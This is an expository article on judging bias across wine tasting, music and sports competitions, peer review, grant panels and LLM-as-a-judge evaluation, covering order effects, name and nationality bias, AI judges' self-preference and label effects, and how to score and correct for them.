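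*Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts* (Ginsburgh, 2003) reports results for all 132 finalists. In an ordinary regression, each higher place in the ranking was associated with 1.5 more points, out of 48, in music critics' later ratings. The two-step method raised this to 2.4 points, and the number of record catalogs that listed a pianist followed the same pattern. However, the first step also used the pianist's gender, which was not assigned by lot and could affect a career in ways other than through the ranking. The margin of error around the 2.4 estimate is also wide enough to include 1.5. These results are therefore better evidence that rank affects careers than of how large the effect is.

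Ginsburgh and Weyers conclude that the finalists seem to be randomly ranked. The data don't support a conclusion that strong, because talent could still have a large influence on the ranking with an order effect of this size.

### The performance just before

A strong performance can raise the next performer's score (assimilation) or lower it (contrast). *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?* (Damisch, Mußweiler and Plessner, 2006) studied successive gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics and found assimilation. According to Slate, the previous gymnast could change a score by up to 0.2 points. For comparison, Jordyn Wieber won the 2011 world title by 0.033 points.

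Other studies of gymnastics have not found this effect. Rotthoff (2015), in *(Not Finding a) Sequential Order Bias in Elite Level Gymnastics*, accounted for the general rise in scores during a competition and found no influence from the preceding gymnast. Helder, in a student thesis on women's apparatus finals with random starting positions, found neither a rise in scores nor an influence from the preceding gymnast. Coaches who order their teams by talent put gymnasts of similar ability next to each other, so neighboring scores would be alike even with perfect judges. If an analysis doesn't fully allow for this, the similarity will look like assimilation.

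Diving scores show the reverse pattern. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* found that pairs at the 2012 and 2016 Olympics scored higher after a poor dive and lower after a good one. A common theory is that judges move a score toward the previous one (assimilation) when they notice similarities between two performers, and away from it (contrast) when they notice differences. Haar (2004), in *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Sequential Judgments*, tested this by asking people to grade two students' exams. The first student did either well or badly, and an apparently unrelated task beforehand led the graders to look for similarities or for differences. The grades moved in the directions the theory predicts, and assimilation was the stronger effect overall. But the theory is hard to use in practice, because an organizer rarely knows in advance whether judges will notice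 similarities or differences.

### Why order changes scores

One explanation is that judges hold back extreme scores early on. A judge who gives the first skater the maximum can't score a better one higher, so it is safer to give middling marks until the general standard becomes clear. Unkelbach and Memmert call this process calibration. If it occurs, good performers should gain from a late place and bad performers should lose from it. Antipov and Pokryshevskaya describe experiments from 2012 in which judges rated the same good performances higher, and the same poor ones lower, when they came at the end of a series. Nearly everyone at an elite contest is good, so calibration would make scores rise as the contest goes on.

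Comparing each item with earlier ones could have a similar effect. If a judge notices what is new in the current performance more than what was special about the previous one, and most of the new features are good, each performance will look slightly better than the last.

A third explanation is fading memory. *When the best appears to be saved for last*, a 2009 paper on choices between options seen in sequence, argues that people's opinions of earlier options drift toward the average as their memories fade, so good options seem less good with time. This can't be the main cause in New Wave or figure skating, where judges score each performance immediately.

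Later singers may also score higher because they try harder after watching their rivals. In that case, their performances are better and the judges have made no error. Observational studies of contests have trouble ruling this out, even when the order of performance is drawn at random. The wine experiment rules it out because every glass held the same wine.

Organizers can give each judge the wines, essays or grant applications in a different order, which is a good remedy because no item then comes early or late for the whole panel. Live performances normally allow only one order, but Antipov and Pokryshevskaya noticed that Eurovision could use two. Its professional juries score a dress rehearsal rather than the broadcast, so the organizers could reverse the running order for one of them. An act that sang early for the jury would then sing late for the viewers.

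### Position bias in AI judges

An AI judge that compares two answers receives both in the same prompt, and one has to come first. A language model processes text from beginning to end, so it processes the first answer without the second, but the second with the first already in its context. The model therefore processes the two answers under different conditions, even when they are equally good.

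Position bias ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested with the answers in both orders. The researchers also use the position flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. They cite earlier studies that found flip rates of 25% to 50%.

Neither the average bias nor the position flip rate is enough by itself. A judge that favors the first answer on coding questions and the second on essays could have an average bias of zero and still change its verdict on most pairs when the order is swapped. The flip rate would show this, but it also includes random changes of verdict, so testers need to repeat judgments in the same order to measure how often the verdict changes by chance.

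Shi and colleagues (2025) included such repeats in *Judging the Judges*, a study of 15 AI judges with more than 150,000 judgments. They found that position bias was not just random variation and differed widely between judges and tasks. The bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the two answers and only weakly on prompt length. Position therefore matters most when a comparison is close, as it does for singers.

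Randomizing the order makes the comparison fair on average, but testers can't measure position bias unless they record which answer came first. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly chose "A", the first answer, on 21 of 29 tasks, and treats this as position bias. But the order was random in each of the 50 runs, which makes the figure hard to interpret whatever "A" means. If "A" always means the same answer, those answers may simply have been better. If it means whichever answer came first, then on the 8 tasks where the verdict never changed, the judge must have picked the same position every time, regardless of content.

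Order and quality can also be confounded in a benchmark, as happens when coaches put their best gymnast last. RewardBench stores the preferred answer first in every pair. A judge that saw the pairs in that order and always picked the first answer would score 100%, so Norman and colleagues randomized the positions before testing.

### Judging both orders

Suppose answer A is slightly better than answer B. An AI judge picks A in 80% of runs when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. On average, the judge picks the first answer 70% of the time (80% when it is A and 60% when it is B), which is 20 points more than the 50% expected without position bias. If a developer always showed B first, A would lose 60% of the time. Averaging over both orders cancels the advantage of coming first, and A wins 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two answers were equally good.

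The random error remains. If the developer runs each order once, A has a 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% chance of winning both comparisons, and B has a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance. The two verdicts disagree the other 56% of the time. The results depend heavily on how the developer handles these split verdicts.

| Treatment of a split verdict | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a tie | 32% | 12% | 56% |
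| Toss a coin | 60% | 40% | none |
| Drop the pair | 73% of those left | 27% of those left | none |

Tossing a coin to settle a split pair gives the same odds as judging the pair once in a random order, so the second call adds nothing. Dropping split pairs makes A look much better than it is. On a real benchmark, dropping them also removes the closest comparisons, which are often the ones the developer cares about.

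For a ranking based on many pairs, the simplest method is to count a tie as half a win for each side. A's average is still 60%, but with less noise than if ties were settled by coin toss. Over 100 pairs like this one, the standard error of A's win rate would be 3.2 percentage points with half-wins and 4.9 with coin tosses. A developer with plenty of material could use the same 200 calls to judge 200 different pairs once each, in a random order. The standard error would be 3.5 points, nearly as good, and the ranking would cover twice as many questions.

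When a particular pair matters, the developer can break a tie with more calls, split equally between the two orders, but detecting a preference as weak as 60% takes dozens of calls. Asking the judge how much better the winner is and averaging the margins from the two orders takes fewer calls. If the judge's errors follow a bell curve and it reports the margins faithfully, A would come out ahead 66% of the time after two calls.

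To check whether split verdicts come from position or from chance, the developer can compare how often the judge disagrees with itself when the answers are swapped and when the order stays the same. In the example, two runs with A first disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two runs with B first disagree 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, for an average of 40%. Swapping the answers raises this to 56%, and the extra 16 points are due to position. This increase always equals the square of the difference between A's win rates in the two orders, here (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16.

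Swapping the order of two answers and averaging the results cancels only the part of the order bias that helps both answers equally. If coming first helps a long answer more than a short one, the average will still favor the long one.

### Several items in one prompt

Developers sometimes put many items into a single prompt because it's cheaper than making a separate call for each. The model then generates each score with the earlier items and their scores in its context, so an item's position and the item before it can both affect its score. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found that when a model rated several qualities of one text in a single response, the earlier ratings influenced the later ones. They tested several ratings of one item rather than ratings of several items, and they used older models, so the size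 of the effect in a current judge still needs to be measured. Developers can do this easily by shuffling the items and checking whether the scores change.

If items must share a prompt, the developer can run it several times in different orders and average the scores. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts every item in every place once, but B still comes directly after A in three of the four runs. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are better because each item appears once in each place and comes directly after every other item exactly once, so influence from the preceding item also evens out.

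When an AI judge scores each item in a separate call and keeps no memory between calls, its score can't depend on when the item came up, which item came before it or how well the judge remembers earlier ones. No human judge can work this way. The advantage disappears if the developer gives the AI judge a running conversation or notes from earlier cases.

Position bias within a pair remains, because a comparison needs both answers in the same context. The bias can also build up when a developer looks for the best of many candidates by comparing each new one with the current favorite, as the wine tasters did. Among candidates of nearly equal quality, a late one has an advantage even if the judge is unbiased, because it has to win fewer comparisons. A developer can avoid this by comparing every pair of candidates in both orders.

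Giving an AI judge a fresh context for each item doesn't entirely remove the calibration problem, because the judge is always scoring the first item of a series and doesn't know the general standard. If it avoids extreme scores for that reason, it does so for every item, which is fair but narrows the range of scores. The developer can counter this by describing the expected range in the instructions or including a few scored examples, as long as the judge sees the same examples in the same order for every item.

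## What the judge knows about who made the item

Wine jurors taste from disguised bottles, but skating judges can see who is skating, and reviewers at many journals can see who wrote the paper. A famous name may make a judge overrate poor work, but it may also be evidence of quality, since people who have done good work before tend to do it again. To measure how much a name changes a score, researchers change the name and keep the work the same.

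### The same paper under another name

Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, selected 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different leading journal. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, and their reviewers could see authors' names.

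Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed that they were handling a published article. The other nine articles went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Of the 18 referees, 16 recommended rejection, often because of "serious methodological flaws". In *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, a commentary published alongside the study, Armstrong (1982) reported asking 22 professors to predict the results. On average, they expected the journals to detect 66% of the articles and reject 42% of those reviewed. The actual figures were 25% and 89%.

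Armstrong also raised the most important objection, which is that one acceptance in nine (11%) is not significantly different from the journals' usual 20%. If every submission had a 20% chance whatever its merits, the journals would accept one or none of nine articles

$$0.8^9 + 9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^8 = 44\%$$

of the time. The names might therefore have made no difference, and the second set of reviewers might simply have disagreed with the first. Presser (1982), in *Reviewer reliability*, made the same charge in a subtitle, "Confusing random error with systematic error or bias". But the 44% assumes that having been accepted once says nothing about an article's chances the second time. If it raised those chances to 50%, a result this bad would occur only 2% of the time. How strongly the study points to bias depends on how reliable the journals were, and it didn't measure that separately.

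Armstrong still thought bias was the best explanation and called for the study to be repeated at journals that hide authors' names. If published articles did just as badly there, the names could not be the cause.

Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, explains that Peters and Ceci had planned a second half of their study, resubmitting rejected papers under the names of well-known authors, but had to abandon it after editors detected the study and institutions intervened. Boudreau adds that an unknown author at an odd-sounding institute is a strong negative signal rather than a neutral one. The articles had also aged, and a reviewer who suspected that one was already in print may have recommended rejection without saying why.

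### A laureate and a novice

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger experiment that included an anonymous version. They used a new finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith, who had about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so affiliation gave neither an advantage. The team kept the paper offline until the experiment was over, so reviewers couldn't look up the authors. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reports.

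In the cleanest comparison, the invitation gave no name, and reviewers saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither on the manuscript itself.

| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |

The paper also scored higher under Smith's name on all six of the journal's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues doubt that reviewers were trying to please Smith, because the reports were anonymous and few reviewers were likely to know the laureate personally. They suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of the author improves the reviewer's opinion of everything else.

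The author's name also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who answered, 39% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who accepted knowing that the author was Inoua were milder than reviewers who found out later. This offset part of the penalty, and Inoua's remaining disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant. A journal that names authors in its invitations may therefore treat unknown authors less harshly than the table suggests, although Smith's advantage remained large.

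The experiment used only one paper, and the gap in fame between its authors was about as wide as any in economics, so its percentages don't carry over to ordinary pairs of authors. But it settles the question that Peters and Ceci left open, because chance can't explain a difference of 42 percentage points across 203 reports.

### When a name is useful information

A reviewer who gives weight to a name may be reasoning well. Suppose a paper seems to deserve a 7, but the reviewer knows that a single reading is unreliable. The best estimate of its quality is a compromise between the reading and the usual standard of the author's work:

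$$\text{estimate} = r \times \text{reading} + (1 - r) \times \text{author's usual standard}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of one reading. If $r$ is 0.34, as found for single NIH reviewers, and a laureate's papers usually merit an 8 and a novice's a 5, the same paper should get 7.7 under the laureate's name and 5.7 under the novice's. Boudreau argues that we can't use the existing experiments to distinguish this kind of inference from plain favoritism, because nobody knows the true quality of the papers.

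Even if one reviewer is right to infer a paper's quality from the author's record, a panel of reviewers who all do so will give the record too much weight. The average of three independent readings has a reliability of about 0.61, so the record should get 39% of the weight in the final score. If each of the three reviewers has already given it 66%, it still has 66% after averaging, because the panel has counted the same information three times. An organizer who wants reputation to matter would do better to hide the names from reviewers and add the author's record once, at the end. Using the record may also be unfair, since a novice with an excellent paper gets a lower score because of the average quality of other novices' papers.

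### What happens when journals hide the names

Blinding, or hiding the maker's identity from the judge, has varying effects on the average score. Boudreau describes an experiment that Rebecca Blank ran at the *American Economic Review*, in which about 1,500 submissions alternated between named and anonymous review. The journal accepted 14.1% of the named papers and 10.6% of the anonymous ones. At the *BMJ*, a medical journal, blinding had the opposite effect. Editors inserted eight errors into one paper and sent it to several hundred reviewers, and those who couldn't see the authors' names had roughly half the odds of recommending rejection. They found no more of the errors than the other reviewers did, about two on average.

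Blinding more consistently affects which authors benefit. The Society for Judgment and Decision Making had separate groups of reviewers score the same 530 conference abstracts with and without names. Each step up in the coauthors' average seniority was associated with a score 0.19 standard deviations higher when names were shown, and almost no difference when they were hidden. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 71 computer science conferences, found a smaller share of papers by newcomers where reviewers could see who the authors were. The conferences chose their own policies, so other differences between them may contribute to that result.

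Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. Blank's referees correctly identified who wrote 46% of the anonymous papers, and 26% of the blinded reviewers at the *BMJ* correctly identified who wrote the paper they were reviewing. Reviewers could tell because they recognized earlier work or noticed which papers the authors cited most. Well-known authors are the easiest to recognize, so blinding works least well for the authors whose names would influence reviewers most.

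### The compatriot effect

Nobody can hide a skater from a judge, so researchers estimate the effect of nationality from the scores themselves. The compatriot effect is the extra score that an athlete receives when a judge from the same country sits on the panel. For each performance, the researcher subtracts the average of the other judges' scores from one judge's score:

$$d = \text{judge's score} - \text{average of the other judges' scores}$$

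All the judges saw the same performance, so its quality cancels out. The researcher then compares the judge's average $d$ for compatriots with the average for foreign skaters. If a judge scores compatriots 5 points higher than the rest of the panel does and foreign skaters 1.5 points higher, the judge is generally lenient by 1.5 points and favors compatriots by 3.5. Without this comparison, general leniency could be mistaken for national bias.

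BuzzFeed News' *Top-Level Figure Skating Judges Consistently Favor Skaters From Their Home Countries* used deviations of this kind to study major competitions from late 2016 to the end of 2017. Across more than 1,600 performances, judges gave skaters from their own country an average advantage of 3.4 points. This is a small percentage of the total scores, which ranged from the 40s to above 220, and averaging nine judges' marks would reduce one judge's effect to about 0.4 points. But at Skate America in 2016, the Russian skater Sergei Voronov finished fourth by 0.20 points, and replacing the Russian judge's marks with the average of the other judges' marks would have put him fifth. The ice dance result at the 2026 Olympics raised the same concern about one judge's marks.

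The journalists also listed 27 judges, out of more than 200, whose pattern had a less than 1 in 100,000 probability of arising by chance. With 200 judges, a threshold that strict should produce almost no false alarms. Sixteen of the 27 were due to judge at the 2018 Olympics.

The effect is common in other sports. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviewed 68 publications, 34 of which tested whether judges favor compatriots. Half of these didn't account for lenient judges. The 12 with the strongest methods all found favoritism, in figure skating, ski jumping, diving, dressage and several kinds of gymnastics. Its size ranged from 13% to 50% of the standard deviation of the judges' scores for a single performance. A judge's favoritism is therefore usually smaller than the ordinary disagreement on the panel, but unlike random disagreement, it pushes scores in the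 same direction every time.

### How the rest of the panel responds

The other judges may react to a biased colleague, and the deviation method alone can't detect this. Suppose a ski jumping judge adds 0.4 points for a compatriot and each of the four other judges takes off 0.1. The deviation is 0.5, but the jumper's total hasn't changed. If the four others each add 0.2 instead, the deviation falls to 0.2 while the jumper gains 1.2 points in total. To find out which is happening, researchers have to compare the other judges' scores for an athlete with and without a compatriot on the panel.

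The economist Eric Zitzewitz made this comparison in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006) and summarized the results for general readers in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014). In ski jumping, the other four judges lowered their scores just enough to cancel the bonus a jumper got from a compatriot judge. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores too, and this accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel. Skaters also gained from having a compatriot on the panel of a different event. Zitzewitz interprets this as vote trading, in which judges exchange favors across events, as they did in the scandals of 1998 and 2002.

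Ski jumping's international federation selects the judges for the Olympics, and Zitzewitz found that it picks the least biased ones. In figure skating, the national federations select the judges, and they pick the most biased. Ski jumping judges who want to go to the Olympics therefore have a reason to be fair, while skating judges have a reason to please their national federations.

This comparison involves only two sports, which differ in other ways too. Ski jumping judges score a short flight whose distance is measured separately, while skating judges assess a long program with many subjective parts. According to Braeunig, only one study has tested for vote trading, and later research on ski jumping didn't find that judges offset a colleague's bias. The evidence that judges favor compatriots is much stronger than the evidence about how their colleagues respond.

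### Intent, taste or familiarity

Judges may favor compatriots on purpose, but they may also prefer the style of skating taught at home, or know their compatriots' routines so well that they notice more of what is good in them. BuzzFeed News' sources mentioned all three explanations, and one former official said that some judges know what their skaters "ate for breakfast". *Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) attributes the bias to how judges and athletes are socialized in their own countries.

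A change in judges' incentives can help separate these explanations, because it should affect deliberate favoritism but not a taste for a style. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a channel of snow. From the 2018/19 season, the organizers dropped the highest and lowest score for each run. Before the change, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other judges did, by 0.43 points out of 100 for men and 0.58 for women. Afterward the differences were −0.10 and 0.21, and in most of the detailed analyses the remaining favoritism was not statistically significant.

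These are the scores judges gave before any were dropped, so the judges had changed their behavior. That suggests they had some control over the bias. Krumer and colleagues think judges may want to avoid the embarrassment of having their score publicly crossed out. The panels also grew from five judges to six at the same time, and an automatic alert for unusual scores followed soon afterward, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

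Zitzewitz found that skating judges were more biased at minor events than at major ones, which also fits deliberate favoritism better than a fixed taste. But if judges were helping their country win medals, the bias should be greatest when a medal is at stake. In Braeunig's review, three studies suggest that it is and seven found no such pattern. Dressage judges also favor horses from their own country, which looks more like taste or familiarity because medals go to the rider's country. Vote trading is deliberate by definition, but the rest of the compatriot effect is probably a mixture of deliberate favoritism and taste or familiarity, and no study has measured the proportions.

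### Self-preference in AI judges

An AI judge faces no pressure from a federation and trades no favors, but it may show self-preference, a tendency to favor text written by the same model or by another model in its family. The early evidence came from models that are now obsolete. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own text from text by others. When the researchers trained models to get better at this, self-preference also grew.

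A judge model may not need to recognize its own writing to favor it. A model assigns a high probability to text it wrote. In another 2024 study, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judge models gave higher ratings than humans did to text to which the models assigned a high probability, whether or not they had written it. This bias resembles the effect of familiarity on a skating judge.

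A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with problems in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, using questions whose answers software can check. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right, and harmful if that answer is wrong and the other is right.

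Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. The harmful kind was concentrated on questions that the judge had answered wrongly. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were more likely to prefer it. Having the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this harmful self-preference. A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because whatever misled it when it wrote the answer misleads it again when it judges. A different model is more likely to catch the error, as Ulery and colleagues found with a second fingerprint examiner.

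The compatriot method also works for essays and advice, which have no answer key. Suppose model A scores its own answers 8.4 on average and model B's 7.6, a lead of 0.8. Judges unrelated to either model score the same answers 8.1 and 7.7, a lead of 0.4. A's estimated self-preference is then 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points, and the rest of its lead reflects quality as the other judges see it. The estimate will be too low if the other judges share A's tastes, so they should come from different model families, and adding human raters is useful for the same reason.

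### Preference leakage

A judge can also favor answers written by another model. Developers often train a new model (the student) on text generated by an existing one (the teacher), and the student picks up some of the teacher's habits. If the judge is the teacher or a close relative, it may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and distinguished three cases: the teacher and judge are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family. In their experiments, judges favored the students of related teachers, and the researchers concluded that this bias is harder to detect than those already known. Readers can't see the connection in a ranking that lists a student under its own developer's name.

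To measure the leakage, a tester can train two copies of one base model, each on a different teacher model's answers to the same questions, then have both teachers compare the two students' answers. If the first teacher picks its own student in 60% of comparisons and the second picks that same student in only 46%, the 14-point gap is due to the judges, since both judged the same answers. A judge unrelated to either teacher can help show which verdict is closer to the truth. Outside testers can rarely do this with commercial models, because they don't know what data the models were trained on.

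A developer that uses its own model to judge its own products is in much the same position as a skating federation that appoints its own judge. The developer should at least add judges from other companies and report their verdicts separately.

### Changing the label

The stated source of a text can change an AI judge's ratings even when the text stays the same. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics, producing 192,000 ratings. With no source given, the models largely agreed with one another. When the statements were attributed to a Chinese person, all four models agreed with them less. The drop was especially clear in DeepSeek's model, even though that model is itself Chinese.

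Any developer can run a similar test by having the judge score the same answer several times under each of four conditions: with no label, with the name of the judge's own model, with a rival's name, and with "written by a human expert". Score differences between labels count as bias only if they are larger than the differences between repeats with the same label. If the judge compares answers, the developer can show it two copies of one answer under different names, then swap the names and the positions separately. Because the copies are identical, a consistent preference for one name can only come from the label.

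Developers can remedy label bias by leaving the names out, which is much easier with text than with skaters. They should also check the text of the answers, because chatbots sometimes mention their own name or maker. The authorship of a published paper is harder to hide, since the judge may have been trained on the paper or be able to find it online.

A judge that passes the relabeling test may still prefer writing from its own model family, because style remains after the name is removed. Favorite phrases, paragraph length and the use of lists can all reveal which model wrote an answer, much as citations revealed authors to Blank's referees. A developer can have another model paraphrase all the answers and see whether the judge's preference shrinks. That model must be unrelated to the judge, because every answer takes on the paraphrasing model's style. But paraphrasing may also remove real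 differences in quality.

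## Turning an impression into a score

After forming an opinion of an item, a judge has to express it as a number, and two judges with the same opinion may choose different numbers. Research on grant review long overlooked this step. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012) noted in *Peer Review of Grant Applications* that studies usually looked at reviewers' scores, not at why reviewers disagreed.

### The same weaknesses, different numbers

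In a 2018 study, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked at the reasons. Researchers can't get records of real NIH reviews, so the team re-created the process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two to four reviewers scored each application and wrote critiques, producing 83 scores in all. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0, with a margin of error reaching 0.14. Reviewers agreed no more in their critiques than in their scores.

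The researchers also counted the strengths and weaknesses in each critique and compared the counts with the score. In UW–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier explains that each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score. For example, one reviewer might add half a point for each weakness and another a full point. All of them had received the same scoring instructions.

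An objection to the ICC of 0 is the narrow range of quality, since all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, add that an estimate of exactly zero can be a product of the calculation. The usual method works out how much the applications' average scores vary, then subtracts the variation that reviewer error alone would cause:

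$$\text{item variance} = \text{variance of the averages} - \frac{\text{error variance}}{\text{reviewers per application}}$$

If the error variance is 1.44 and each application has three reviewers, error alone should give the averages a variance of 0.48. If the averages have a variance of 0.45, the formula estimates the variance between applications as −0.03, and the software reports zero. With few reviewers and similar applications, this can easily happen even when the applications really differ. Erosheva and colleagues also point out that NIH asks reviewers to place applications on a scale that covers every possible submission. Scores collected that way can't show whether reviewers could separate the best applications if asked to do only that.

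The objection is weaker against the finding about translation, because reviewers can use a scale differently however good or bad the applications are. But counting weaknesses is crude, because a reviewer who lists one fatal flaw should give a worse score than one who lists four minor ones.

A larger experiment used a wider range of applications and still found little agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. Half of the proposals were original versions that NIH had rejected before funding a revision. The average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, compared with the 0.61 that Erosheva and colleagues found in real NIH scores. Some of that gap probably comes from the choice of proposals, since even the rejected half won funding after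 revision.

Members of grant panels seem to know that their numbers mean different things. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) counted 71 occasions on which members of four mock panels talked about what a score should mean, for a total of about 31 minutes. After discussion, agreement within panels rose from 0.08 to 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. When a panel settles on its own meaning for a 3, its members' scores become more consistent with each other but no closer to those of other panels. Panels that talked more about scoring also converged more, but with only four panels, this is weak evidence that the talk caused the convergence.

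### How a scale adds error

Every judge has private thresholds, the levels of quality at which a 3 becomes a 4 or a 4 becomes a 5. Small differences in thresholds matter most near a cutoff. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding cutoff of 2.0 to reviewers' scores, which ran from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers made the same funding decision on 81% to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart for the weaker applications. If two reviewers give an application a 3 and a 4, both reject it, but if they give it a 1.8 and a 2.1, one funds it and the other rejects it.

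Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. Suppose one judge gives two essays a 9 and a 5, and a more cautious judge gives them a 6 and a 7. They disagree about which essay is better, but the first essay wins on average, 7.5 to 6, because the first judge's scores are further apart. An organizer can correct for this by rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread, if every judge scored a similar mix of items.

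Even judges who agree about every aspect of an item may weight the aspects differently. If two reviewers both give a proposal a 2 for significance and a 5 for its methods, and one puts 70% of the weight on significance while the other puts 70% on methods, their overall scores will be 2.9 and 4.1. Rescaling their scores doesn't help, because the gap depends on the proposal. On a proposal that is equally good in both respects, the same two reviewers would agree exactly.

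Scoring each aspect separately and combining the marks by a fixed formula solves the problem of weights, but it leaves the halo effect that Huber and colleagues suspected in the reviews of Vernon Smith's paper. Because a general impression influences every mark, a set of marks can look more informative than it is. If a judge's marks on four criteria each have an independent error of 1 point, the error in their average is 0.5 points. If a mistaken general impression adds another 1-point error that all four marks share, the error in the average is

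$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} = 1.12$$

points, and adding more criteria could never bring it below 1.

### Estimating quality and thresholds separately

Item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can also separate an item's quality from a judge's thresholds. For scores on an ordered scale, researchers often use the graded response model:

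$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the item, on a scale where the average item is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The threshold $\beta_k$ is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of $k$ or more. The discrimination $\alpha$ measures how sharply the judge's scores change with quality. If $\alpha$ is 0, the scores don't depend on quality.

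*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* describes two judges on a five-point scale, one that uses all five scores and one that uses only 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the first, judge A, has thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1 for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second, judge B, has thresholds of 1 for a 4 and 2 for a 5. Both have a discrimination of 2.

Judge B gives an answer of quality 0.8 a 3 with a probability of 60%, a 4 with 32% and a 5 with 8%. Judge A scores a weaker answer, of quality 0.2, and most likely gives it a 4. The weaker answer gets the higher score 41% of the time and the better one only 25%; the rest are ties. Both judges understood the answers, but they use the scale differently. Judge B's 3 covers everything below a quality of about 1, which is roughly 84% of all items if quality follows a bell curve, while judge A's 3 covers only about a third.

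Fitting the model means finding the qualities, thresholds and discriminations that make the observed scores most probable. The judges have to score some of the same items, because otherwise you can't distinguish a harsh judge from one who happened to receive poor work. The model also assumes that all the judges are judging a single quality. Judges who weight the criteria differently break that assumption, and their disagreement shows up as low discrimination. Like the item term in the score model, $\theta$ includes any error that all the judges share.

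### Splitting the mark in figure skating

Under skating's old system, each judge gave a skater two marks out of 6.0, one for technical merit and one for presentation. These marks served mainly to rank the skaters. The sport replaced that system with today's element and component marks after the 2002 Salt Lake City Olympics, where allegations of biased judging led officials to award duplicate gold medals (Reuters, *Olympics-Figure Skating turns to AI to tackle judging controversies*).

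Since the change, published base values have determined how much a triple jump is worth compared with a double, which individual judges used to decide. The change also produced far more data for checking judges. The ISU has analyzed more than 750,000 element marks and almost 270,000 component marks from 78 international events to look for inconsistency.

But each judge still decides privately where a +2 ends and a +3 begins, and many still favor compatriots, as the previous section described. Splitting the mark may also have made the job harder. Paolo Pizzocari, a former international judge, told Reuters that officials must assess dozens of criteria within seconds and that "we judge by intuition, not by processing a thousand parameters at once." If he is right, many of the separate marks come from one general impression. The detailed marks have not ended disputes either. At the Finlandia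 Trophy in November 2025, experienced ice dance teams complained that some of their elements had received junior-level scores.

Grant review has had similar trouble with separate criteria. In Forscher and colleagues' experiment, reviewers scored five aspects of each proposal as well as its overall impact, and agreement was low on all of them. Scores for a proposal's significance would need at least 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35. Forscher and colleagues suggest this is because reviewers can count publications and past grants, and they warn that such a shortcut can be reliable without being valid.

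### What machines measure in skating and gymnastics

Machines can take over some of the counting and measuring. The ISU has been testing a system of six cameras around the rink that measures the rotation, height and distance of jumps and the positions of spins. Technical panels currently judge by eye whether a jump was fully rotated, and medals can depend on that decision. The ISU wants to use the measurements to support these panels first and may later build them into the scores. As of February 2026, it had not set a date for using the system in competition. Its director general, Colin Smith, said the system could let judges concentrate on artistry.

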